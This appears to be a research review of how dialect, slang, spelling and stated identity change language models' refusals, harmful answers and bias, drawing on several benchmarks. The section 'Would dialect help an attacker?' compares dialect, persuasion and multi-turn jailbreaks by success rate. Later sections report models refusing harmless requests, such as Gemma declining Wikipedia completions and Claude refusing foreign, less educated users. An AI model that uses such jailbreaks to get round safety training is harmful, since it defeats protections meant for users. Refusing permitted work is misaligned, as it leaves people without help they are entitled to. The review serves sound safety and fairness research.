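AIR-Bench includes risky prompts in dialect, but its reported refusal rates combine them with prompts in standard English. Zeng and colleagues wrote 5,694 prompts on 314 topics drawn from 8 sets of government rules and 16 company policies. A GPT-4 model rewrote the initial prompts in "uncommon dialects", and people corrected the results. If every initial prompt received one dialect version and one persuasive version, about 1,900 of the prompts are in dialect. The researchers tested 22 models, whose average refusal rates ranged from 15% to 89%, and reported refusals by topic but not by wording. They have published the prompts and answers, so others may be able to calculate separate rates for dialect.

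No comparable test across several chat models seems to exist for AAE or Indian English. The closest recent work is *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), which tested Nigerian Pidgin. Pidgin is a creole with a largely English vocabulary, and linguists usually treat it as a separate language. It is further from standard English than AAE is, so results for Pidgin are at best a rough guide to other varieties.

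The study has two strengths that SORRY-Bench lacks. A native speaker translated all 400 prompts into Pidgin without machine help, and people graded the answers. There are 100 prompts each on hate speech, harmful instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes, and more than half of the 400 are new prompts about Nigerian situations. Six models answered every prompt. Two native speakers of each language scored a sample of about 120 answers per model in each language, and a third person settled disagreements.

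| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Pidgin | Refusals, English | Refusals, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 34% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 47% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 69% | 67% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 5% | 4% |

The share of harmful answers roughly doubled from English to Pidgin for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Each rise is nearly three standard errors, and both remain significant after correcting for the six models tested. The changes for the other four could be due to chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave almost the same results in both languages, so refusals can carry over to Pidgin, although the study cannot show what in Gemini's training caused this.

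For Llama 3.3 70B, the change came from the answers it gave when it did not refuse. The harmful share of those answers rose from 26% in English to 48% in Pidgin. The model refused 38% of the prompts in English and 36% in Pidgin, a negligible difference with samples of this size, so a study that counted only refusals would have missed the change.

The comparison depends on the graders applying the same standard in each language. Anyanwu and colleagues found good agreement between the two graders of each language, but this cannot show whether the Pidgin graders were stricter than the English ones. The comprehension scores suggest that standards did vary. According to the graders, GPT-4o mini understood only 50% of the English prompts, which is hard to believe of a model built mainly for English. It refused 47% of them, so the graders may have counted its refusals as failures to understand.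 If so, they apparently did not do the same for Gemini, which refused 69% and scored 98% for comprehension.

### Would dialect help an attacker?

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safety training should have prevented. Dialect is a useful jailbreak only if models comply more often with requests in dialect and their answers are good enough to use. The attacker must also be able to produce the dialect, and any safety filter must let the exchange through. No easier method should work better.

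Some models clearly comply more often with harmful requests written in dialect or slang. But the benchmarks report a net effect, which can understate the gain for an attacker who tries both versions. In the earlier invented example, that attacker would succeed with 32 more requests than with standard English alone, not just the net 18. But a second attempt in standard English would also succeed with some requests that failed the first time, because answers vary between runs. A fair test would compare the dialect version with that second attempt, and none of these studies does this.

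**Usefulness.** A judge that finds substantial help in an answer has not checked whether the help is correct or goes beyond what a web search would provide. The number of answers rated unsafe also depends on the judge. On the original requests, the other judge that Latif and colleagues used found a fifth as many unsafe answers from GPT-5.5 as SORRY-Bench's judge did, and about a quarter as many from the two Claude models. If the same proportion held for slang, GPT-5.5's rise of 9 points would shrink to about 2.

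The Pidgin study has more direct evidence on this point. Its harmful instructions category contains the prompts most likely to interest an attacker, since an answer counts as harmful only if someone could act on its steps. Across the six models, 27% of the answers to these prompts were harmful in both English and Pidgin, and 52% were refusals in both. The overall rise in Pidgin must therefore have come from the other three categories, of which stereotypes had the highest rate of harmful answers, at 44%. The study scored about 180 answers to harmful instructions in each language, so it could have missed a difference of several points, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's in SORRY-Bench.

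Models may also understand a request less well the further it is from standard English. In *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, switching from English did not consistently produce more harmful answers. The share of answers that were neither harmful nor refusals rose sharply, often because the model had misunderstood the request. English dialects are much easier for models than these languages, but Lin and colleagues found that models solved fewer reasoning problems in AAE. An attacker who needs accurate technical help might get a worse answer by asking in dialect.

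An attacker does not need to know how any community speaks to write a request in dialect or slang. GPT-4 wrote the dialect and slang in SORRY-Bench, and GPT-4o's fulfilment rate still rose. A model may refuse to rewrite some harmful requests, as GPT-5.4 did for Kim and colleagues, but an attacker can imitate slang without its help. These results therefore show what happens when someone disguises a request in an invented dialect, and should not be treated as evidence about people who speak a real one.

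The evidence on filters comes from a different setting, the screening of prompts for image generators. Kim and colleagues found that the OpenAI moderation filter's detection rate for harmful text was 3.1 percentage points lower in AAE and 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English. A gap of that size would help an attacker only occasionally. A filter on the model's output may be unaffected, because a model can answer a dialect request in standard English.

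The case for dialect as a practical attack is weakest when dialect is compared with easier methods, such as persuasion in ordinary English. In SORRY-Bench, GPT-4o's fulfilment rate rose by 14 points with dialect and by 52 to 65 points with persuasion. In seven of the eight models, even the least effective kind of persuasion raised the rate more than dialect did. OpenChat was the exception, but it already helped with 68% of the original requests. For each of the two Claude models, the average rate with persuasion was more than twice the average for the writing styles.

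The comparison slightly favours persuasion. A persuasive version adds a reason or a claim about the user, so the request is not strictly the same, and some of the extra help may be a reasonable response to the stated purpose. Xie and colleagues also noticed that persuasion can produce lists that look helpful but do not fulfil the request, which a judge might wrongly count as fulfilling it. These problems are unlikely to account for the whole gap. GPT-4o's fulfilment rate was 95% with the most effective persuasion. Even if a third of those answers were misjudged, the rate would be 63%, compared with 44% in dialect.

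Attackers have other alternatives besides persuasion. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that translating a single request has become mostly ineffective, while longer conversations in English succeeded 53% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) found that plain translation into Chinese dialects left the success rate at 0 to 8%. An attacker can also choose a model that rarely refuses. Two of the small reasoning models in the audit by Latif and colleagues helped with about 83% of the requests in their original wording, although models this small probably give less expert answers.

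GPT-5.5 does not fit this pattern. Persuasion did not change its average rate of 17.0%, and none of the 20 kinds of rewriting produced a higher rate than slang. VibeThinker-3B, a small open model, showed a similar result after Latif and colleagues retrained it to be safer. Before the retraining, its worst result was 58.8%, with persuasion. Afterwards, its average with persuasion was 15.7%, below its rate of 19.0% on the original requests, and slang became its worst style at 23.4%. These are two models, and slang raised the second model's rate by only about 4 points, but the results suggest that writing style could become a larger part of the remaining weakness as developers train models to resist persuasion. For GPT-5.5, it would then be harder to dismiss claims of a "dialect jailbreak" on the grounds that an easier method exists, at least among single requests of the kinds in this benchmark.

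Both benchmarks applied one kind of rewriting at a time, so they cannot show whether dialect makes an attack that already works more effective. That may matter more to a determined attacker than the effect of dialect alone.

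## Regional spelling and misspelling

Dialect and slang change several features of a request at once, but a change of spelling can leave the words and grammar unchanged. Regional spelling and misspelling need separate treatment because they differ in how often they appear in a model's training data. A correct regional spelling such as "colour" appears many times, but so many misspellings are possible that a particular one, such as "colpor", may never appear.

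### How models process two spellings

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, often of 100,000 or more. Developers usually build the list by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common strings therefore become single tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces. "Color" is usually one token, while "colour" may be one token or may be split into pieces such as "col" and "our".

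The tokeniser does not mark "colour" and "color" as the same word, so the model learns this from context. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and training adjusts these numbers to improve its predictions of the surrounding text. Since both spellings appear near words like "bright" and "hair", their numbers end up similar. If the tokeniser splits "colour" into several tokens, later stages of the model combine them.

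Nguyen and Grieve (2020) found that British and American spellings had more similar representations than most informal spelling variants did, according to *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* (Nielsen, Kirov and Roark, 2023). *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) reports the same for ten newer models, all fairly small. It compared the models' representations of sentences that differed only in regional spelling, on a scale where 1 means identical. At the final stage of processing, the average similarity was 0.989, compared with 0.928 when characters were altered at random and 0.814 for unrelated sentences. Even unrelated sentences scored highly, probably because most were short templates such as "The word is" followed by the test word, so the differences between the scores are more informative than the scores themselves. Changing the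 regional spelling lowered similarity about 6% as much as substituting an unrelated sentence did, and altering characters lowered it about 39% as much.

### Spelling conventions in older models

Nielsen and colleagues tested whether a British spelling in a text makes a language model more likely to predict another. They used Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, which predate today's chat models and their safety training. They first looked for passages in T5's training text that contained two words with regional spellings. Both spellings were American in 74.6% of these pairs, both were British in 14.7%, and the rest were mixed.

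They then tested T5 on sentences such as "My preferred words are flavour, …, and tree" and compared the probabilities of "harbour" and "harbor" in the gap. They used about 16,000 word pairs in 29 sentence templates. After an American spelling, T5 assigned 86% of the probability to the American form of the missing word. After a British spelling, it assigned only 61% to the British form, and this fell to 52% with ten neutral words in between. GPT-2 behaved similarly.

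T5 apparently learned most British and American spellings word by word, rather than learning a general pattern such as "-our" going with "-ise". Nielsen and colleagues tested this with ten invented pairs of words, such as "glavour" and "glavor". Changing the first word from American to British spelling raised the probability of a British second word by 47 percentage points when both words were real, but by only 12 points when the second word was invented. If newer models also learn spellings word by word, they could handle "colour" perfectly and still be less reliable with a rare British spelling.

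### American English as the default

Nayeem and Rafiei traced the preference for American English from the training data to the finished model. They used 1,813 pairs of British and American forms. Of these, 1,538 differ in spelling and the rest differ in vocabulary, such as "torch" and "flashlight".

| Stage | Measure | American | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six collections of pretraining text | Share of spelling variants | 73–87% | 13–27% |
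| 21 post-training datasets | Share of all variants | 76% | 24% |
| BeaverTails (safety data) | Share of all variants | 83% | 17% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety data) | Share of all variants | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o's tokeniser | Average tokens per spelling variant | 2.65 | 2.77 |
| GPT-4o's answers to factual questions, in "English" | Share of answers | 79% | 21% |
| The same, in "British English" | Share of answers | 45% | 55% |

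The safety datasets have a more American spelling mix than post-training data as a whole, but together they still contain about 63,000 British forms. These counts are approximate because the method ignores context. It counts "program" as American, although British writers use it for software, and "dialogue" as British, although many Americans write it.

Eight of the nine tokenisers needed only 3% to 5% more tokens for British spellings, and the ninth showed no significant difference. A model's country of origin does not reliably predict how its tokeniser handles British spellings. StableLM 2 comes from a British developer, but its tokeniser splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does.

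Nayeem and Rafiei also measured the probability each model assigned to the British and American versions of a sentence, using only sentence pairs with equal numbers of tokens. They tested five models, each before and after post-training, and the British version was less probable in all ten cases. Before post-training, each token in the British version was on average 17% to 26% less probable than in the American one. After post-training, the gap was 21% to 34%, and it had grown for all five models.

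Post-training may therefore strengthen the American default, though the comparison cannot identify which part of post-training is responsible. The gap may also be smaller in ordinary use. "The word is colour" contains no sign that the writer is British until the last word, but in a longer British message, earlier British spellings would make later ones more likely, as they did for T5. A model can also assign a low probability to a spelling and still interpret the word correctly.

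### The missing test of refusals

No published study appears to test whether models refuse differently in British and American spelling, although a small test, or one inside a larger benchmark, would be easy to miss. Nayeem and Rafiei did not test refusals.

The indirect evidence suggests that any difference is small. Models represent the two spellings as nearly the same and have seen both in pretraining, and safety datasets contain both. Many harmful requests would not change, since words like "bomb" and "fraud" have only one spelling. The main reason to expect some difference is that the safety data and the post-trained models both lean further towards American English. A difference of more than one or two percentage points would still be surprising.

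A matched-pair test could show with fairly little work whether regional spelling affects safety behaviour. Researchers would collect harmful requests containing at least one word with a regional spelling, along with similar harmless requests. They would change only the spelling, not vocabulary such as "lift" and "elevator", and would check words such as "programme" by hand because their spelling depends on meaning. Each version would go to the model several times, and the judge would see the American version of every request. The statistical analysis would be the same as for dialect pairs.

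The test would need two controls. Sending the American version twice would show how often the outcome changes by chance. Inserting a wrong letter where the British spelling adds one, as in "colopr", would show whether any unfamiliar form has the same effect. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), a comparison of how people and models judge unconventional spellings, used a similar control, replacing those spellings with invented words.

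The main difficulty would be the number of requests needed. If the two spellings produce different outcomes in one pair in ten, as in the earlier invented example, researchers need about 2,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect. With SORRY-Bench's 440 requests, they could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. The result would also overstate the effect on British users, because many of their requests contain no regional spelling.

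### Misspelt harmful requests

SORRY-Bench tests misspelling directly, because one of the rewritten versions of its 440 harmful requests contains spelling mistakes. The table gives the results for all eight models, with standard errors calculated as if the samples were independent.

| Model | Fulfilment rate, original requests | Change with misspelling | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
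| Gemma 7B | 0.18 | +0.12 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.22 | +0.08 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | +0.05 | 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | +0.02 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | +0.01 | 0.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.68 | +0.01 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.35 | −0.02 | −0.6 |

The average change is about 3 points, and only the rises for Gemma and Llama 3 8B exceed sampling error. Gemma's rise is clear, but Llama 3 8B's only just passes the Holm–Bonferroni correction for eight models. It might not pass with exact figures, since the published rates are rounded to whole points.

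Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write the misspelt requests, as they did for the dialect version, so the wording may have changed as well as the spelling. Rewording alone probably does not explain the two rises, because when GPT-4 turned the same commands into questions, Gemma's fulfilment rate fell by 1 point and Llama 3 8B's rose by 2.

Misspelling and dialect affected models differently. Gemma helped more often with misspelt requests but slightly less often with dialect and slang. GPT-4o helped more often with both, but the increase was nearly three times as large for dialect as for misspelling. A general weakness for unusual text would have affected the same models in both cases. Gemma's results may be explained by its refusals depending heavily on particular words, which misspelling alters and dialect often leaves intact, but the published averages cannot confirm this.

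These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. Latif and colleagues found that misspelling was one of six writing styles that made little difference, on average, to the commercial models they tested.

### Misspelt medical questions

Besides refusal, cautious behaviour includes recommending a doctor, which is usually the safe response when a patient describes a worrying symptom. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether typos and other changes to a patient's message that are irrelevant to the diagnosis affect this advice.

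The study used 147 health questions from Reddit and 61 questions that GPT-4 wrote as if from cancer patients, along with short medical records. Each message was altered in nine ways. For typos, a program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions. For "colourful" language, a model added exclamations and words such as "wow" and "really". GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med each answered every version three times. The smaller Llama 3 model then recorded whether each answer recommended managing the problem at home, visiting a clinician, or receiving a resource such as a lab test.

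The study controls well for chance. The researchers measured how often the advice changed when they resent the original message, and subtracted this from the rate of change for the altered messages. The table gives the results for advice to manage at home, in percentage points. The last column covers cases where clinicians had judged that the patient needed more care.

| Change to the message | Advice changed, either way | Advice changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
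|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | +7.0 | +1.0 (not significant) | +1.8 |
| All lower case | +6.0 | +5.2 | +4.6 |
| Uncertain language | +9.8 | +3.0 | +2.3 |
| Colourful language | +12.9 | +6.5 | +5.9 |

Typos made the advice less consistent but did not clearly shift it towards managing at home. They reduced recommendations to see a clinician by 1.9 points (interval 0.2 to 3.6). Informal wording and writing everything in lower case, which changes no spelling, each had a larger effect.

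MIT News blurred this distinction in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, which reported that all nine changes led to a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage. The study's closest figures include changes in both directions. The average shift towards managing at home was 4.6 points, and the shift for typos was 1.0.

The models' settings in the main test allowed random variation, so the researchers repeated the test with this variation set to zero. The results are hard to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. In the text, the researchers take the baseline rate of change to be 0% and report that altered messages changed the advice in 24% of cases, but the table lists 24% as the baseline and 24.8% for typos. Depending on which is right, typos changed the advice about managing at home in about a quarter of cases or in less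 than 1%.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested how accurately models diagnosed 1,333 cases, most of them from medical exams, presented as written descriptions or as conversations. Typos reduced accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the format. Swapping the patient's gender, adding exclamation marks and changing letter case had similar effects, so the drop does not seem specific to spelling. The models may have seen some of these exam questions in training, in which case any change could make a memorised answer harder to recall.

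The typos were meant to represent patients with limited English or little experience with technology, but real patients probably make different mistakes. In the published example, "few" becomes "feWw" and "should" becomes "gshould", whereas people tend to hit neighbouring keys or spell words by sound. Training data contains many more of the errors people make, so a model may be less affected by them.

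It is also unclear whether doctors' decisions would be more consistent than the models'. A related study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared four models with 36 medical students and found that uncertain and colourful language affected the models' decisions more than the students', but it did not include typos.

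## Sounding like a member of a group and saying that one belongs to it

A user can reveal their identity to a language model through an identity statement or a dialect cue. An identity statement explicitly says that the user belongs to a group, such as "I am Singaporean". A dialect cue is a feature of the user's language that suggests a group without naming it, such as the particle "leh" at the end of a sentence. Few people state their race or nationality before asking a question, but some chatbots remember details from earlier conversations, so a single statement may affect many later answers.

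Developers can search training data for the names of groups more easily than for a dialect. Safety training may therefore make a model respond carefully when a user writes "I am Black" but not when a user writes in African American English. Models do treat the two differently, though not always in the way researchers have claimed.

### Users who describe themselves

The early evidence on identity statements comes from models that newer ones have replaced. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some from science exams and some about common misconceptions. They asked every question both with a short user biography before it and without one.

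In one comparison, the four biographies differed in education and country but had the same hobbies and very similar language. Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama 3 answered 88.7% correctly with no biography and between 66% and 77% with any of the four, and it did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. Its drop seems to come from having a biography at all.

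Claude also refused more often when the biography described a foreign, less educated user, declining 10.9% of questions compared with 3.6% with no biography. For example, it refused to tell a user described as a Russian villager which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, but answered "nuclear" when given no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of questions for every type of user.

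Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Some of these replies imitated broken English. The 43.74% appears to be a share of the refusals, not of all responses. If so, and if American and foreign users are weighted equally, about 3% of Claude's answers to less educated users were condescending.

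Many of these biographies mix identity statements with dialect cues. The less educated American writes "schoolin'" and "talkin'", and the Russian leaves out articles. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such biographies are caricatures. But nonstandard English alone probably did not cause the extra refusals, because Claude refused the less educated Americans 3.0% of the time, slightly less often than it refused users with no biography.

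Identity statements also affected which borderline requests GPT-3.5 refused. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, had the model write five self-introductions for each of several groups, then sent it sensitive requests after each one. They kept only requests that drew a refusal after at least one, but not all, of 22 trial introductions. This makes differences between groups easier to find, but they would be smaller across ordinary requests, because a model always answers or always refuses most of those.

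The user's stated politics had the clearest effect. GPT-3.5 refused 44% of requests for conservative positions when the user had claimed to be conservative and 76% when the user had claimed to be liberal. For liberal positions, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. It also refused requests for prohibited information more often for women than for men, and more often for Asian Americans than for other ethnic groups. These demographic results are less certain, because two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group could also produce significantly different refusal rates for prohibited information. Part of the difference between groups may therefore come from the particular introductions used. The model also refused fans of one American football team, the Los Angeles Chargers, more often than fans of another, the Philadelphia Eagles.

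In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of naming a group with other causes of false refusal. They gave 16 openly available models three harmless tasks: judging whether a text was offensive, whether a text was polite, and whether one sentence followed from another. In each case they asked how a certain kind of person, such as a Black person or a Muslim person, would answer, using 15 of these personas and nine wordings. The persona was an imagined judge and not the user, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models respond when users state their own identity.

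The choice of model had the largest effect on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the questions and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. The newer Llama and Qwen models hardly ever refused, but Google's Gemma 2 refused more often than the first Gemma. The refusal rate, averaged over the models and the two more sensitive tasks, was 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a white one and 4.3% for "a man". Naming either race led to more refusals than giving no race, which is consistent with models reacting to racial terms in general.

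Wording ranks last on average, but it mattered a lot for some models. Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the offensiveness questions when it could answer freely. Its average over all three answer formats was 13.2%, so it must have refused almost none of them when the prompt told it to give only a label. With a model like this, one extra sentence in the instruction can remove nearly all the refusals that a persona causes.

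### Judging a speaker by dialect

Research on dialect cues has mostly measured how models judge speakers, not whether models refuse their requests. The best-known study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), is the journal version of the preprint discussed earlier, which found that models showed stronger stereotypes in response to texts with more AAE features.

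Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from sociolinguistics called the matched guise, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They put a tweet in AAE or SAE into a prompt that never mentions race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For each adjective, they took the logarithm of P(adjective | AAE) / P(adjective | SAE) and averaged it over many tweets. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after an AAE tweet and 1% after its SAE version, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. A score of zero would mean that dialect makes no difference.

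Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These were also among the top five adjectives that American students chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but the adjectives they associated with AAE were all negative.

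Some of the tweets came in pairs, an AAE original and an SAE translation. These appear to be the pairs in which Harvey and colleagues found more swearing on the AAE side, so swearing may account for part of the difference. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because single grammatical features, such as the habitual "be", also triggered the stereotypes. Tests with Appalachian English and with noisy text showed that a general bias against dialects or errors was not an adequate explanation either.

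The stereotypes carried over to decisions. The models associated almost every job less strongly with AAE speakers than with SAE speakers. The jobs they linked most strongly to SAE, such as professor and economist, usually require a degree, while those they linked to AAE included cook, guard and singer. The strength of the association explained about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models favoured conviction for 68.7% of the AAE texts and 62.1% of the SAE texts. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they favoured death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the AAE texts and 22.8% of the SAE texts. No court works this way, and the test only recorded which outcome a model gave a higher probability, but it does show that dialect alone can shift a decision when a model has little other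 evidence.

The comparison most relevant to safety training is between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained on human feedback. The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the model judged | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of AAE, from their tweets | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Judgements about the named group improved greatly, while the change in judgements about AAE speakers was not statistically significant. Each figure is based on nine prompts, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected, and the two models also differ in ways other than human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE speakers equally. Preference training may even disadvantage AAE, since Haq and Saldías cite evidence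 that reward models tend to prefer SAE.

A model that rates a speaker poorly won't necessarily refuse their requests or give them poor answers. The low rating could matter most when the model assesses people for someone else, such as an employer. Fleisig and colleagues studied a separate question, how ChatGPT responds to dialect speakers themselves, and found that its responses were worse in several respects.

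### Comparing two speakers

Dialect bias seems to get worse when a model compares people, as it does when an employer uses it to rank applicants. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets in AAE and SAE on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. The models rated each tweet alone in one test and both tweets together in another.

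AAE tweets received worse ratings than SAE tweets on almost every trait in both tests, and for most traits the gap was larger when the model saw both tweets together. When DeepSeek saw them together, it gave the AAE tweets an average of 3.24 for incoherence and the SAE tweets 1.84. The averages for sophistication were 1.57 and 2.52, but those for determination were nearly equal, at 3.00 and 3.03. Across all traits, DeepSeek's effect size was on average 52% larger than when it rated the tweets separately.

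Labelling the tweets as AAE or SAE widened the gaps further for DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini in the side-by-side test. Kondapally and colleagues think this conflicts with the finding that models express positive views when race is explicit. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group without showing a text, whereas Kondapally and colleagues presented the label with a tweet. A model may have learned to praise a named group and still rate that group's speech as incoherent, whether or not the speech is labelled.

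When asked to rate tweets separately, Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the SAE tweets, usually citing rules against profiling or judging people. The three-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors if each tweet counts once, so it could be due to chance. Llama was assessing the tweets rather than replying to the people who wrote them, so these figures aren't evidence that it refuses users who write in AAE. Refusing to rate a stranger's intelligence from a tweet is also arguably the right response. In the side-by-side test, Llama refused 11% of the pairs. The other two models almost never refused.

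Llama's refusals also make its bias results harder to interpret, because Kondapally and colleagues left them out of the analysis. The remaining ratings cover only about 60% of the tweets in the test that presented tweets separately and 89% in the side-by-side test, so some of the difference between the two tests may reflect which tweets remained. DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini do not have this problem.

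Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from Llama by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They used the model's own rating of each SAE tweet as the correct rating for both tweets in the pair. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half of the traits, though the paper's lists of those traits conflict. When the model compared the two tweets, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

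After fine-tuning, the refusal rate fell to 5.5% for AAE tweets and 2.9% for SAE tweets. The gap stayed close to three percentage points, but the model was now almost twice as likely to refuse an AAE tweet as an SAE tweet. The lower refusal rates may not be an improvement, because training on numerical ratings also taught the model to judge people from their tweets, which it had often declined to do before.

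### The claimed "dialect jailbreak"

Only Haq and Saldías measured refusals in an experiment that tested both identity statements and dialect cues. They concluded that AAE and Singlish produce a "dialect jailbreak" that reduces refusals to near zero, but their counts do not support this conclusion for AAE.

Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B received about 2,200 unfinished Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Each sentence came after one of six instructions. The plain instruction asked for "a short one-sentence response to this prompt". Three others added a statement of the user's identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this". The last two gave the instruction in AAE or Singlish, without a statement of identity. The Wikipedia text stayed in standard English.

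Qwen never refused, so the claim about refusals rests on Gemma alone. The table gives Gemma's refusals out of 2,201 prompts for each instruction.

| Instruction | Soft refusals | Open refusals | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a "Black" statement | 630 | 7 | 637 | 28.9% |
| SAE with a "White" statement | 440 | 15 | 455 | 20.7% |
| SAE with a "Singaporean" statement | 408 | 6 | 414 | 18.8% |
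| AAE, no statement | 116 | 3 | 119 | 5.4% |
| Plain SAE, no statement | 95 | 5 | 100 | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no statement | 16 | 2 | 18 | 0.8% |

Haq and Saldías emphasise that the refusal rate fell from 28.9% with the "Black" statement to 5.4% in AAE. But this comparison both removes the statement and adds the dialect. The plain instruction, which has neither, was refused 4.5% of the time, so removing the statement is enough to explain the whole drop.

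The AAE instruction produced 19 more refusals than the plain one, a rise of 0.9 points, or about 1.3 standard errors if the samples are independent. Both instructions used the same sentences, so a paired analysis might show that the rise is more than chance, but it could not change the direction of the difference.

The statistical analysis hides this because it groups the plain SAE instruction with AAE and Singlish under the label "implicit". The main estimate for this label is a change of −4.17 in the log-odds of refusal, which multiplies the odds (the number of refusals divided by the number of other responses) by about 0.015. But the analysis uses the "White" profile as its reference, so this estimate compares the plain instruction with the "White" statement, neither of which is in AAE or Singlish.

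Haq and Saldías also report that the odds of refusal were 99.88% lower without a statement. This figure pools all three instructions that lack one, including plain SAE. In the raw counts, Gemma refused 1,506 of 6,603 prompts with a statement and 237 of 6,603 without, so the odds fell from 0.295 to 0.037, a reduction of 87%. The published figure is more extreme because the analysis allows some sentences to draw refusals more readily than others and estimates the effect for a given sentence. The method is legitimate, but readers could easily take 99.88% to mean that refusals almost vanished.

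"Jailbreak" is also the wrong word for this experiment, because completing a sentence from Wikipedia is harmless. Almost all the refusals were soft. Open refusals are the closest thing here to safety behaviour, but there were only three in AAE, five in plain SAE and two in Singlish, too few to compare. Haq and Saldías leave it to future research to test whether the effect extends to malicious requests.

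### What the identity statements did

The experiment gives better evidence about identity statements than about dialect. The "Black" and "White" instructions differ by one word, and Gemma refused 8.3 points more often with "Black", a gap of more than six standard errors. The gap also appeared among the sentences that Gemma refused under some instructions and completed under others. With this model and template, a user who claimed to be Black clearly received worse service than one who claimed to be white.

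However, most of the increase did not depend on which race the user claimed. The "White" statement raised the refusal rate by 16.1 points over the plain instruction, about two thirds of the rise that the "Black" statement caused. All three statements also gave the user's gender and occupation and asked for help. The request for help is probably not the cause, because the AAE and Singlish instructions included one too. The experiment would have needed a statement that gave only the gender and occupation to separate their effect from that of race.

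A personal introduction may have made Gemma treat the exchange more like a conversation, and so ask for the rest of the sentence more often. In one reply to the "Black" user, it completed the sentence and added "Good luck with your sales work". Li, Chen and Saphra noticed that GPT-3.5's replies also became chattier after an introduction. The model used fewer stock refusal phrases as a result, but it did not refuse less overall.

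The position of the statement could also matter. Haq and Saldías write that they put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, but their table of templates appears to show it in the user's message. If it was in the system prompt, it differed from the dialect instructions in both position and content.

### The Singlish result and the shift in tone

The Singlish instruction did lower Gemma's refusals, from 100 prompts with the plain instruction to 18. That difference of 3.7 percentage points is nearly eight standard errors, too large for chance in the choice of sentences to explain. Since the sentences were harmless, refusing fewer of them served the user better and was not a safety failure.

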